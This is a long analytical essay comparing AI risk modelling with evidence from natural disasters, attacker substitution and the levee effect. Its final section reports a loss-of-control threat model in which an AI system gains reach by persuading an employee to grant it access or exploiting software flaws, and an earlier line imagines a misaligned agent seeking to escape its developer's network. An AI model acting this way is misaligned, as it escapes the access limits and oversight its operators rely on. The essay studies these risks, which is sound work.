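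The model allows different measures to be compared by how many times they halve expected harm. Its main estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented 75 per cent of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, slightly more than one halving. Preventing all of that harm would leave about $18 billion, not quite two halvings. To get below $1 billion by restricting access, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, which takes six halvings. Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing restriction achieves this, and they do not estimate what either approach would cost. For biological attacks, which could be far deadlier, they found too little evidence to estimate expected harm.

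*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes similar difficulties across the field. Modellers do not agree on the best methods, and they have no past AI catastrophes to check their results against. Most modellers assume that their inputs are independent but seldom justify the assumption. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the field "nascent" and notes that experts' judgement may be needed where data on rare, severe harms are missing, although the limits of such judgement for AI have not been explored enough.

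Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about rankings. Two models may rank interventions the same way even if their estimates of yearly damage are very different, and someone choosing between interventions needs a ranking. However, matching rankings are weak evidence if the models share the same errors. Many models cover only a short list of scenarios, so they include the full benefit of a safeguard against a listed misuse but underestimate the benefit of offline backups or a broad limit on capability, which would also help in unlisted scenarios.

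When costs differ greatly, errors of this kind may not change which option should come first. If each halving costs a tenth as much through backups as through a restriction on models, backups should come first even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. If the two costs are within a factor of two, current risk models are too imprecise to rank the options.

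## What deaths in natural disasters show about vulnerability

Unlike AI risk modellers, who have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against, disaster researchers have thousands. EM-DAT, the largest public database of disaster deaths, is maintained by a research centre in Belgium and covers more than 26,000 disasters since 1900. Researchers can use such records to see how much death tolls differ when the hazard is roughly the same, and whether tolls fall as societies prepare. These comparisons are the main evidence that vulnerability often determines how many people die.

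### Rich and poor countries

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. India, for example, had 14 major earthquakes, which killed 32,117 people, or about 2,300 per earthquake. The United States had 18, which killed 143, or about eight per earthquake. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

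Some of that gap comes from how strong the earthquakes were and where they struck, rather than from how well people build. Much of India's toll came from the magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Gujarat in 2001, which killed 20,005 people according to NOAA's earthquake catalogue (2024). The 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles killed 60, but at magnitude 6.7 it released less than a twentieth as much energy. India also has about ten times as many people per square kilometre, and several of the strongest American earthquakes of the period shook deserts or thinly settled parts of Alaska. If density alone accounted for a factor of ten, stronger shaking and weaker buildings would together still have to explain a factor of nearly thirty.

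Weak buildings probably explain a good part of that. India has had a national seismic code since 1962, but enforcement has been poor, and the Gujarat earthquake brought down modern apartment blocks as well as village houses. A lecture abstract from IISER Kolkata, an Indian research institute, attributes most of the contrast between places like California and Chile and places like India and Iran to building quality. It also mentions a geological difference, which is that earthquakes in continental interiors occur on thousands of faults that rarely move and are often unknown until they do. People there have had less reason to expect an earthquake and prepare for it.

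High income does not guarantee a low death toll either. Exactly a year after Northridge, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Kobe in Japan. Both earthquakes hit heavily populated areas of rich countries before dawn, but NOAA lists 6,434 deaths for Kobe, more than a hundred times the Northridge toll. The fault ran beneath the crowded city, where many people lived in old wooden houses with heavy tiled roofs.

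Haiti and Chile are another common comparison. In January 2010, an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck about 25 kilometres from Port-au-Prince and killed at least 220,000 people, according to the UN figure in Live Science's *13 of the biggest natural disasters in history*. Six weeks later, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 off Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 525. Chile had revised and enforced its seismic code for decades, while Haiti had no effective code. But the Chilean epicentre was about 100 kilometres from the nearest large city and more than 300 from the capital, so the difference in deaths overstates the effect of the codes.

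Two earthquakes in New Zealand show how much distance from a city can affect the death toll. In January 2011, *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) contrasted Haiti's earthquake with one of the same magnitude that had killed nobody in New Zealand in September 2010. The New Zealand earthquake's epicentre was in farmland about 40 kilometres from Christchurch. Less than six weeks after the article appeared, a weaker earthquake struck within ten kilometres of Christchurch's centre and killed 185 people. The city had essentially the same buildings, laws and officials both times.

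### Inequality and corruption

A fair comparison of countries therefore has to allow for where and how strongly the ground shook. Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005), in *Earthquake fatalities*, did this for 269 large earthquakes between 1960 and 2002, controlling for magnitude, depth and distance from population centres. They found that deaths were higher where incomes were low and inequality was high. Their explanation is that building codes and their enforcement require people to agree on who pays. In a very unequal country, rich and poor may fail to agree, and the rich then protect themselves and leave the poor at risk. This is stronger evidence than the contrast between India and the United States, although income and inequality may also reflect other causes of weak construction.

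Corruption could add to earthquake deaths because finished walls hide whatever the builder left out. Ambraseys and Bilham estimated how corrupt each country would be if corruption depended only on income. They found that about 83 per cent of the deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries more corrupt than their income predicted. This figure is hard to interpret because they do not give those countries' share of the people living near active faults. If that share were also 83 per cent, the figure would show no link with corruption. They acknowledge that their statistics cannot fully separate corruption from poverty and have no predictive value.

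In *Corruption Kills*, Cevik and Jalles (2023) studied deaths from all kinds of natural disaster in 135 countries from 1980 to 2020. Within each country, deaths per head were higher when perceived corruption was higher. The effect of income was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They estimate that each point on a six-point scale of corruption adds about 2 per cent to deaths. That appears to imply a difference of about 13 per cent from one end of the scale to the other, far less than the sixfold difference they report between the least and most corrupt countries.

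### Deaths per person exposed

Changes over time offer a different kind of evidence. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, used records from Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, to analyse 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016. They wanted to calculate the share of exposed people who died, but the records give only the centre of each event, not the area it affected.

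They therefore drew a circle around each centre and used population maps to estimate how many people lived inside it at the time. For river and coastal floods, they counted only the people on land that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. They then divided the deaths by the number of people exposed. Nobody knows the right size for the circle, so they repeated the calculation with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometres.

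Suppose a storm kills 50 people and the circle contains a million. The mortality rate is 0.5 per 10,000. Doubling the radius might raise the population in the circle to four million and lower the rate to 0.125. The rate for any one storm therefore depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of radius, but the trend does not if the errors are similar in every decade. Formetta and Feyen found a decline with all four radii. On average, the rate was about 6.5 times lower in 2007–2016 than in 1980–1989, with most of the improvement early in the period. Poorer countries improved faster than richer ones, but their rate was still 4.4 times as high at the end of the period.

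Better reporting may account for some of the decline. The number of recorded events rose by about 17 each year, and Formetta and Feyen used the median mortality rate across events for each hazard in each year. If the additional events were mostly small floods that earlier records would have missed, the median would fall even if people were no safer. Medians also give almost no weight to the worst disasters. The total number of deaths showed no significant trend, though the exposed population was growing.

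Deadlier events are less likely to escape notice. Cael, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, used EM-DAT to analyse nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and extreme temperatures since 1988. The study, published in December 2025, uses a model with two parts. One describes how often deadly events happen. The other describes how deadly they are, using a formula for the chance that an event which has killed more than a threshold number u kills more than u + y:

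**P(more than u + y deaths) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here σ sets the typical scale of the excess deaths, and ξ sets how quickly the chance falls as the toll rises. For large tolls, 1/ξ plays the same role as k in the hazard curve. If ξ is 1 or more, the formula has no finite average, so one new disaster can greatly change an average calculated from decades of records. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) uses the same approach with a threshold of one death. In both models, the frequency and deadliness of events can change over time.

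Cael found that deadly floods and storms in Asia had become rarer and less deadly. Appell, in *A new look at trends in human deaths due to climate extremes*, writes that Asia's extreme floods and storms did not become less frequent. Both can be true if fewer of those events now kill enough people to count as deadly. According to Appell's summary, events with 30 or more deaths killed 511,875 people in Asia between 1988 and 2024. Cael estimates that another 350,000 people (95 per cent interval 220,000 to 560,000) would have died if vulnerability had stayed constant while the population grew. The reduction is about 40 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

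The interval covers statistical uncertainty but not the possibility that something else caused the decline. Cael considers development, infrastructure, warnings and emergency response the most plausible explanation. The model does not measure housing or warnings directly, so the reasoning resembles the argument by elimination in *At Risk*. It is more persuasive here because population growth and heavier rain should have raised the death toll.

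Africa and Europe did worse than Asia. According to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, deadly floods and storms became more frequent in Africa, apparently because more people were living in flood-prone places. In Europe, deaths from extreme temperatures rose as heatwaves became more common relative to cold spells. These increases came mainly from greater exposure in Africa and a change in the hazard in Europe, so they don't contradict the finding that Asia became less vulnerable.

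### Bangladesh's cyclones

Bangladesh shows how a country can reduce deaths from cyclones. Its coast is low and crowded, and it lies at the head of a funnel-shaped bay that raises the water in front of a storm. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* counts about 1.5 million deaths from 70 cyclones since 1797 and identifies storm surge as the main cause of death.

The first storm in the table struck in November 1970, when Bangladesh was still East Pakistan. The death tolls for 1970 and 1991 come from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. The 2007 figure comes from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*, and the 2020 figure from Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters, but investment is needed* (2024).

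| Cyclone | Strength | Deaths in Bangladesh | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | Category 3 | About 300,000 | Few shelters; poor warnings |
| Gorky, 1991 | Category 5 | About 139,000 | Trained volunteers, but far too few shelters |
| Sidr, 2007 | Category 4 or 5 | About 3,500 | Better forecasts; many more shelters |
| Amphan, 2020 | Category 5 at sea, much weaker at landfall | 26 | Thousands of shelters; warnings by phone |

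After cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed about 20,000 people, the government built two-storey buildings that could double as shelters, but it had built only 132 before 1970. Many people on the coast knew the 1970 storm was coming, but they had almost nowhere to go. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes how warnings improved afterwards. Since the 1980s, the weather service has forecast each storm's path, strength and landfall. Warnings reach villages through radio, flags, sirens and mosque loudspeakers, and since 2009 people have also been able to hear them by phone.

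In the early 1970s, the government and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme to carry these warnings from house to house. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) describes 76,000 volunteers in 3,801 village units, each with ten women and ten men. Before a storm, they go through the village with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help elderly and disabled people, pregnant women and children reach a shelter.

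Having equal numbers of female and male volunteers addresses women's particular vulnerability to cyclones. In 1992 there was only one female volunteer for every six men. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93 per cent of the deaths in 1991 and almost 83 per cent in 2007. Many women delayed leaving because custom expected them to stay indoors, care for children and avoid men outside the family. Haque and colleagues add that some women avoided shelters for fear of harassment.

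The 1991 cyclone suggests that warnings and volunteers were not enough without shelters. It killed about 139,000 people even though the programme was nearly two decades old. The country built many more shelters afterwards, while incomes, literacy and roads also improved. Haque and colleagues show that deaths fell as the number of volunteers rose, but almost anything that grew over those decades would probably show the same pattern. Although Haque works for the programme, the group acknowledges that many other efforts contributed.

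There is probably no correct way to divide the credit for lives saved between storm warnings and shelters. Either one alone saves few people, because people need to know that a storm is coming and have a shelter to go to. If the two together save 10,000 people, it makes no sense to attribute 5,000 lives to each.

Luck also helped. Sidr came ashore near low tide, and the Sundarbans mangrove forest absorbed part of its force. Amphan weakened before landfall and struck the Indian side of the border first, so comparing its 26 deaths with the 300,000 of 1970 exaggerates the improvement. Comparing the 1991 cyclone with Sidr in 2007 is fairer. Both storms were very strong, but Sidr killed about one-fortieth as many people, and the tide and the forest are unlikely to explain more than part of the drop.

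Disaster researchers would call much of this success a temporary reduction in exposure. The people who survived in shelters were out of the water's path, but the houses they left were often as weak as before. That kind of protection depends on a day or more of warning.

### Floods and income

*Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality* (Ferreira, 2011) presents evidence against a simple link between wealth and safety. It covers 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008, using maps of the flooded areas and the people living in them. Across all countries, a country twice as rich had about a quarter fewer deaths in a flood of the same size with the same number of people exposed. Lower corruption was also associated with fewer deaths.

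Both links disappeared when the analysis compared each country only with itself in other years. In years when a country had higher income or less corruption, floods of a given size did not kill measurably fewer people. Floods did become smaller and less frequent as income rose, perhaps because richer governments build dams and control where people can build. Ferreira concludes that income and institutions affected deaths only indirectly, by changing the size and frequency of floods.

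This does not overturn Kahn's result, because the two analyses address different questions. A country cannot rebuild its houses or train its emergency services in one good year, so the protection that wealth buys may take decades to appear. Comparing a country with itself over time removes those slow differences. In the same analysis, deaths still fell by about 2.6 per cent a year in all countries for unidentified reasons. Ferreira thinks these may include faster international aid.

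If Ferreira is right about the mechanism, part of what looks like lower vulnerability in rich countries is a reduced hazard. A dam reduces the hazard by preventing floods, whereas a warning reduces vulnerability by helping people survive them. The measure of flood size combines duration, area and severity, so it cannot fully separate the two effects. A government that lets empty fields flood to spare a town would appear to have had a larger flood. Ferreira suggests this could explain the odd finding that less corrupt countries had larger floods.

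### A few events make up most of the deaths

The floods in Ferreira's data killed about 261,000 people, an average of 119 per flood. One event, apparently the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, caused 138,000 of those deaths. Cyclone deaths are even more concentrated in a few events. According to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, two storms, Gorky in Bangladesh and Nargis in Myanmar in 2008, caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009.

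Trends over short periods therefore depend on whether they include an exceptionally deadly disaster. The Standard's *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up* reports 305,156 deaths from weather disasters between 2015 and 2025, down from 354,428 in the previous decade. Nargis killed about 138,000 of those people in the earlier decade, and without it the later period would have had more deaths. Similarly, disasters killed 16,753 people in 2024, compared with an average of 65,566 a year over the previous twenty years, and EM-DAT attributes the low toll mainly to the absence of any mass disaster.

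Researchers disagree about how many people the largest disasters killed. Ambraseys and Bilham found estimates for the 2010 Haiti earthquake ranging from under 85,000, which they consider probably accurate, to 300,000. The gap between those estimates is more than three times the average annual death toll of all disasters worldwide. Haque and colleagues put the deaths from the 1970 cyclone above one million, over three times the usual figure.

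Heat deaths are harder to count because officials often record them as deaths from heart disease or other illnesses. Formetta and Feyen found that heatwaves appeared deadlier in richer countries, which they attribute partly to poor reporting in poorer ones. Their records include 68,312 deaths from the European heatwave of 2003. A comparable heatwave in a country that issues few death certificates might barely appear in the data.

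The databases also miss successes, because a storm that a well-prepared country survives without deaths or serious damage may not qualify as a disaster. The records for that country then contain mostly events that did harm despite its preparations, which makes preparation look less effective than it is. Small events missing from the records of earlier decades have the opposite effect and make progress look greater than it was, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

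### Hazards beyond the known range

Few countries were better prepared for earthquakes and tsunamis than Japan in March 2011. About 18,500 people died or went missing after the magnitude 9.1 earthquake, most of them in the tsunami and relatively few in collapsing buildings. Officials had planned for smaller earthquakes off that coast. Geologists had found traces of a comparable tsunami in the year 869, but planners had given this evidence little weight. The water rose to nearly 40 metres in places. It flowed over the ten-metre sea wall at Taro, which had made some residents feel safe, and flooded many official evacuation sites.

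Even so, preparation saved many lives. About half a million people lived in the flooded area, and more than 95% survived, many because they ran for high ground as soon as the shaking stopped. The sea walls failed because the wave was higher than their designers had planned for, but the habit of evacuating helped at almost any wave height.

Nargis shows what can happen when people lack such a habit. It struck Myanmar less than six months after Sidr struck Bangladesh, and killed about forty times as many people. Storms as strong as Nargis were known in the Bay of Bengal, and strong cyclones were familiar in Bangladesh, but the part of Myanmar that Nargis hit had no recent experience of a storm like it. Few people there received a clear warning or had a shelter to run to.

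Strong evidence shows that societies can greatly reduce deaths from recurrent hazards within a known range, although individual estimates are uncertain. Asia's floods and storms became less deadly even though they did not become milder, and Bangladesh cut its cyclone deaths by a large factor while still a poor country. People there had seen many storms, knew roughly how high the water could come, and could learn from each failure. The nearest AI counterparts are AI-enabled fraud and ransomware attacks on hospitals. They happen often, most victims survive them, and defenders can count the losses and see which precautions worked. Unlike cyclones, however, attackers can change their methods in response to those precautions.

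The same evidence is much less informative about an engineered pandemic deadlier than any known disease, or about loss of control over AI. Cael can extrapolate from many smaller African floods and storms to estimate that a storm as deadly as Daniel, which devastated Libya in 2023, should strike Africa about once in two centuries. No comparable record exists for these AI catastrophes. Nobody knows where they would lie on society's fragility curve, and a 6.5-fold fall in the mortality of median weather disasters does not help to determine this.

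After 2011, Japan began planning for two kinds of tsunami. Sea walls have to stop the kind that recurs every century or so. For the largest and rarest tsunamis, planners accept that towns may flood and concentrate on getting people out. The closest equivalents for AI are measures that do not depend on predicting the attack, such as making sure a hospital can run without its computers. These measures would have to work without the minutes of warning that people on Japan's coast had from the earthquake.

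## Whether the hazard changes when defences improve

Building shelters in Bangladesh does not change a cyclone's track, but a ransomware gang that finds one hospital well defended can attack another. An analyst who changes one factor in the risk equation and holds the others fixed misses such reactions. With AI, the factors may change together, because attackers choose their targets, protection encourages people to take more risk, and societies can become more vulnerable as they come to rely on AI.

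### Attackers who pick the weakest target

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as "a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability". A gang with an AI model is a threat, and so is a misaligned AI agent looking for a way out of its developer's network. A model that misreads scans is only a hazard, because its errors are not aimed at the hospitals least able to catch them.

Suppose that something disables the computers at one of ten hospitals each year, and that the affected hospital then has a 50 per cent chance of closing. A random accident, such as a burst pipe in the server room, is equally likely to affect any of the ten. An attacker who knows how well each hospital is defended will attack the weakest. The table gives the yearly chance that a hospital closes.

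| Defences | Random accident | Attacker who finds the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Five hospitals hardened to 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Nine hospitals hardened to 10% | 14% | 50% |
| All ten hardened to 30% | 30% | 30% |

Hardening five of the ten hospitals cuts the average harm from accidents by 40 per cent but does nothing against the attacker, who moves to one of the other five (target substitution). Hardening nine gives no protection against an attacker who can find the tenth. Spreading the effort evenly across all ten cuts the harm from both accidents and attacks by 40 per cent, and costs no more than hardening five if each percentage point of reduction costs the same.

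Real attackers fall somewhere between the two columns. If half of them choose at random and half find the weakest hospital, hardening five cuts the harm by 20 per cent. AI may push attackers towards the right-hand column, because an agent that can probe thousands of networks overnight can easily find the weak ones.

### The formula for terrorism risk

American officials have used a version of the risk equation to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. It multiplies threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the resulting scores are a poor guide to spending. The formula ignores correlations between the factors, the risks it produces can't simply be added up, and its inputs are subjective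 and ambiguous. Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) showed how a defender's own analysis can change the risk. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. That leaves the third attack, so the ranking would be wrong because the attacker knew it. A different attacker, unsure what would succeed, might copy whichever attack the experts rated most promising, so even a random ranking would come true.

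An attacker's patience also matters. Suppose a port's guards leave a gate unwatched one day in ten, and attacks succeed on those days and no others. An attack on a random day has a 10 per cent chance of success, but an attacker who waits for an unwatched day succeeds every time.

Brown and Cox's main example has two possible attacks, A and B, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B has a 60 per cent chance. The defender can afford either to cut the death toll of one attack to 100,000 or to cut the toll of both to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the obvious prediction is that they will choose B. On that prediction, defending against B alone leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the money.

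But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, in which case the attacker tries A. Defending against B alone now leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting the money leaves 144,000. If the attacker can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work, defending against B alone leaves 342,000 expected deaths, and splitting the money still leaves 144,000. Brown and Cox therefore recommend the defence with the fewest expected deaths in the worst case when nobody knows what the attacker might learn.

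They also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because an attacker who learns that both attacks would fail may not attack. But by their own numbers, better information makes successful attacks more common. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72 per cent of the time but always succeeds, while an uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If AI helps attackers with this kind of research, it could make attacks rarer and still raise the number that succeed.

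Barry Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead without showing how often it does.

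The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences "philosophically suitable". That is compatible with most of Cox's critique, because a function, unlike a product of three fixed numbers, can let the threat depend on the defences. The calculations that compare halving the frequency of AI-enabled attacks with doubling the strength of hospitals also treat the threat as fixed. They hold if attackers choose targets without regard to their defences, but they overstate the value of strengthening only some hospitals if attackers look for the weaker ones.

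### How often attackers switch

American airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s to stop hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced attempts to seize buildings but increased assassinations.

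The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website summarises a 2006 review that combined five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied, and the change in the total was not statistically significant. The added security may still have been useful, because a hijacked airliner may carry hundreds of people, so the same number of attacks could cause fewer deaths if fewer were hijackings. The five studies covered mostly the same two decades, which makes them weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

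Other research finds less substitution. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found both displacement, in which attacks moved elsewhere, and diffusion of benefits, in which attacks the detectors were not meant to stop also declined. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime. Displacement was the exception, and where it occurred it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

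In Mexico, Ford fitted some new models with Lojack, a device for recovering stolen cars, but only in certain states. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) reports that theft of those models fell by 48 per cent in the protected states, and that only 18 per cent of this reduction moved to the same models in unprotected states.

The effect of a defence on the hazard may depend on whether attackers can tell which targets have it. A visible lock may send a thief to the next car, but a hidden device makes every car riskier to steal because thieves don't know which cars have one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines Lojack, a hidden anti-theft device, in American cities. Car theft fell sharply in central cities, and rates of other crimes barely changed. Owners who paid for Lojack received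 less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people bought it. A hospital that hides false records among its real ones to expose intruders may protect other hospitals in the same way, and it has the same weak incentive to pay.

These reassuring results may apply only partly to attackers who use AI. A car thief has to travel to reach an unprotected state, but a ransomware gang can reach a hospital on another continent as easily as one nearby. Payment-card fraud is a closer comparison. When many countries introduced chip cards in the 2000s, counterfeit cards became much harder to use in shops, so fraudsters moved to online purchases, where nobody inspects the card. Australia and France later reduced online fraud with stronger identity checks and real-time monitoring.

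In the United States, which switched to chips in 2015, online fraud did not surge. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculated that online fraud on the largest debit-card networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Hayashi offers two possible reasons. Fraud in shops remained easy because American cards kept their magnetic stripes and often needed no PIN. American companies had also built defences against online fraud by then, since online shopping was much bigger in 2015 than when other countries switched.

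If Hayashi is right, the amount of substitution depends on how easy the next target is. Defenders who secure one route should therefore expect the most substitution when that route is actually closed and an easy one is still open. A fall in attacks on the defended hospitals is poor evidence of success on its own, because the attackers may have either given up or gone elsewhere.

### When hardening still helps

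Attackers' ability to choose can also make defences more effective than the risk equation implies. Suppose an attack costs a gang $300,000 and a successful one earns a $1 million ransom. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the gang expects to make $200,000. If all ten hospitals cut that chance to 25 per cent, the gang expects to lose $50,000 and has no reason to attack. Halving the chance of success then prevents all the harm instead of half. But if AI reduces the cost of an attack to $50,000, every hospital would have to cut the chance of success below 5 per cent to make attacks unprofitable. Terrorists and hostile states, who do not need to make a profit, may be harder to deter.

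Hardening also helps when some targets matter much more than others. Suppose an attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and has ten possible targets, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing if attacked. One is a laboratory whose failure would kill 1,000 people, while the failure of any other target would kill 100. The attacker chooses the laboratory, with 500 expected deaths. If hardening cuts its chance of failure to 10 per cent, expected deaths fall by 80 per cent to 100, and the attacker still prefers the laboratory. Once the chance drops below 5 per cent, the attacker switches to another target, and further spending on the laboratory saves nobody until the other nine are hardened too.

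Securing shared components protects best against substitution. If all ten hospitals run the same software, repairing a flaw in it leaves no unrepaired neighbour to attack, though an attacker can still look for a different flaw. A defender can therefore do more to prevent catastrophic harm by securing the few suppliers and sites on which millions of people depend than by hardening half of all hospitals to a high standard.

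### The levee effect

Defences can also change the behaviour of the people they protect. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White noticed that levees (banks that hold back a river) could encourage people to build on floodplains. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people come to regard the land behind it as safe. When a flood overtops the levee, it strikes more houses than it would have before the levee was built. Disaster researchers call this the levee effect. In terms of the risk equation, the levee increases exposure to rare floods.

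For decades, the evidence that levees encourage development behind them came mostly from case studies. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined a national database of American levees with decades of land-use maps. After a levee was built, urban areas on the protected floodplain expanded 62 per cent faster than before. Expansion in the surrounding counties also sped up, by 29 per cent, so only part of the change can be due to the levees. Relative to the county trend, growth behind the levees sped up by about a quarter.

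Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared areas with and without levees and found that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50 per cent. The effect lasted for decades but faded over time.

Both results are consistent with levees usually doing more good than harm. Suppose a plain floods once every ten years on average, and a levee reduces this to once a century. If the population grows by 3 per cent a year with the levee instead of 2 per cent without it, the plain has about a third more people after thirty years. The expected number of people flooded each year is still 87 per cent lower, because floods are a tenth as likely, but the largest disaster is about a third bigger. The levee is a good choice if the aim is to reduce average losses, but less clearly so if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe from which a society can't recover.

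Averages can also hide the fact that some people end up worse off. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

The levee effect varies by place and over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding and colleagues' own account of their work, reports that some counties grew more slowly after their levees went up. Across the country, the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues credit regulation, including a national flood insurance programme created in 1968 and a 1977 presidential order on floodplain management. The timing fits, although other changes in the same years could have contributed. Miyuki Hino, who studies urban planning at the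 University of North Carolina, says that "avoiding development in floodplains is doable" in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024).

### Resilience as a reason for earlier release

A similar effect with AI would begin with real improvements in defence. Hospitals install backups, software companies fix flaws in their products, and a developer concludes that the public can now withstand a model that would have been too dangerous to release a year earlier. If the improvements halve the harm from each attack but releasing the model earlier doubles the number of attacks, expected harm is unchanged.

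Some proposals already link release to defences. Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence would loosen as developers demonstrated adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses a powerful model to repair important software, and as it repairs more, releasing a model of similar ability to the public becomes easier to justify. Both approaches can be reasonable. A town with a good levee can sensibly use some of the land behind it, and patients and scientists benefit when a useful model comes out sooner.

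A developer might rely on defences that exist only on paper, or that protect large companies but not small hospitals. Economists use the term "moral hazard" when people take more risk because others will bear part of the harm. A family that builds behind a levee can lose its own house, but an AI developer would probably pay for only a small part of the harm from a premature release, so it has a stronger reason than the family to overestimate the protection.

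Nobody can infer the size of this effect for AI from levees. Georgic and Klaiber could compare land with and without protection, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their release dates depend on many things, including competition. A developer racing a rival might release on the same day regardless of how well prepared hospitals were. In that case, resilience work would reduce harm, and earlier releases would not offset the benefit.

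Capability thresholds that ignore the state of society have an advantage, because a developer can't relax them by pointing to a resilience fund. A compromise would let a threshold change only after defenders had shown in realistic exercises that they could withstand the model.

Liu and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that governments will fund a technical fix and neglect deeper weaknesses. They call this a possible moral hazard for policymakers, and their examples include AI safety research and greater capacity to produce vaccines. But vaccine capacity reduces vulnerability to a pathogen, which suggests that any measure that looks complete can create this danger, whichever factor it addresses. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller among researchers, who have to publish something new and so have a reason to keep looking for other dangers.

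The two worries support opposite policies only if a government has to choose between restraining models and protecting hospitals. A government that does both can guard against both worries by judging each effort separately, so that progress on one does not excuse delay on the other.

### The state of vulnerability

AI can increase the vulnerability of the society that uses it, whereas an earthquake fault does not lead a town to build weaker houses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes how this could lead to loss of control. A society is in what the paper calls a "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and enough access to resources to cause loss of control if something went wrong with it.

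The name is slightly misleading, because the condition combines a hazard (the system's capabilities) with exposure (what it can reach). Stix and colleagues concentrate on reach, since nobody yet knows which capabilities would be sufficient. They ask where people deploy a system, what it could do there, and what it is allowed to do. An AI system that can only recommend settings for a power grid has less reach than one that can change them, even if both run the same model.

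A series of reasonable decisions could lead to the state of vulnerability. A power company might first let a model suggest settings to its engineers. After a year without errors, the company lets the model change the settings itself while an engineer watches. It then ends the night shift because the engineers have had nothing to do. Stix and colleagues expect economic gain and competition to wear down people's initial caution.

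The AI system could also create the condition through its own actions. It might persuade a poorly informed employee to give it more access, or exploit a software flaw to reach resources that nobody meant it to have. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face gained this kind of access, but not enough to put control in doubt.

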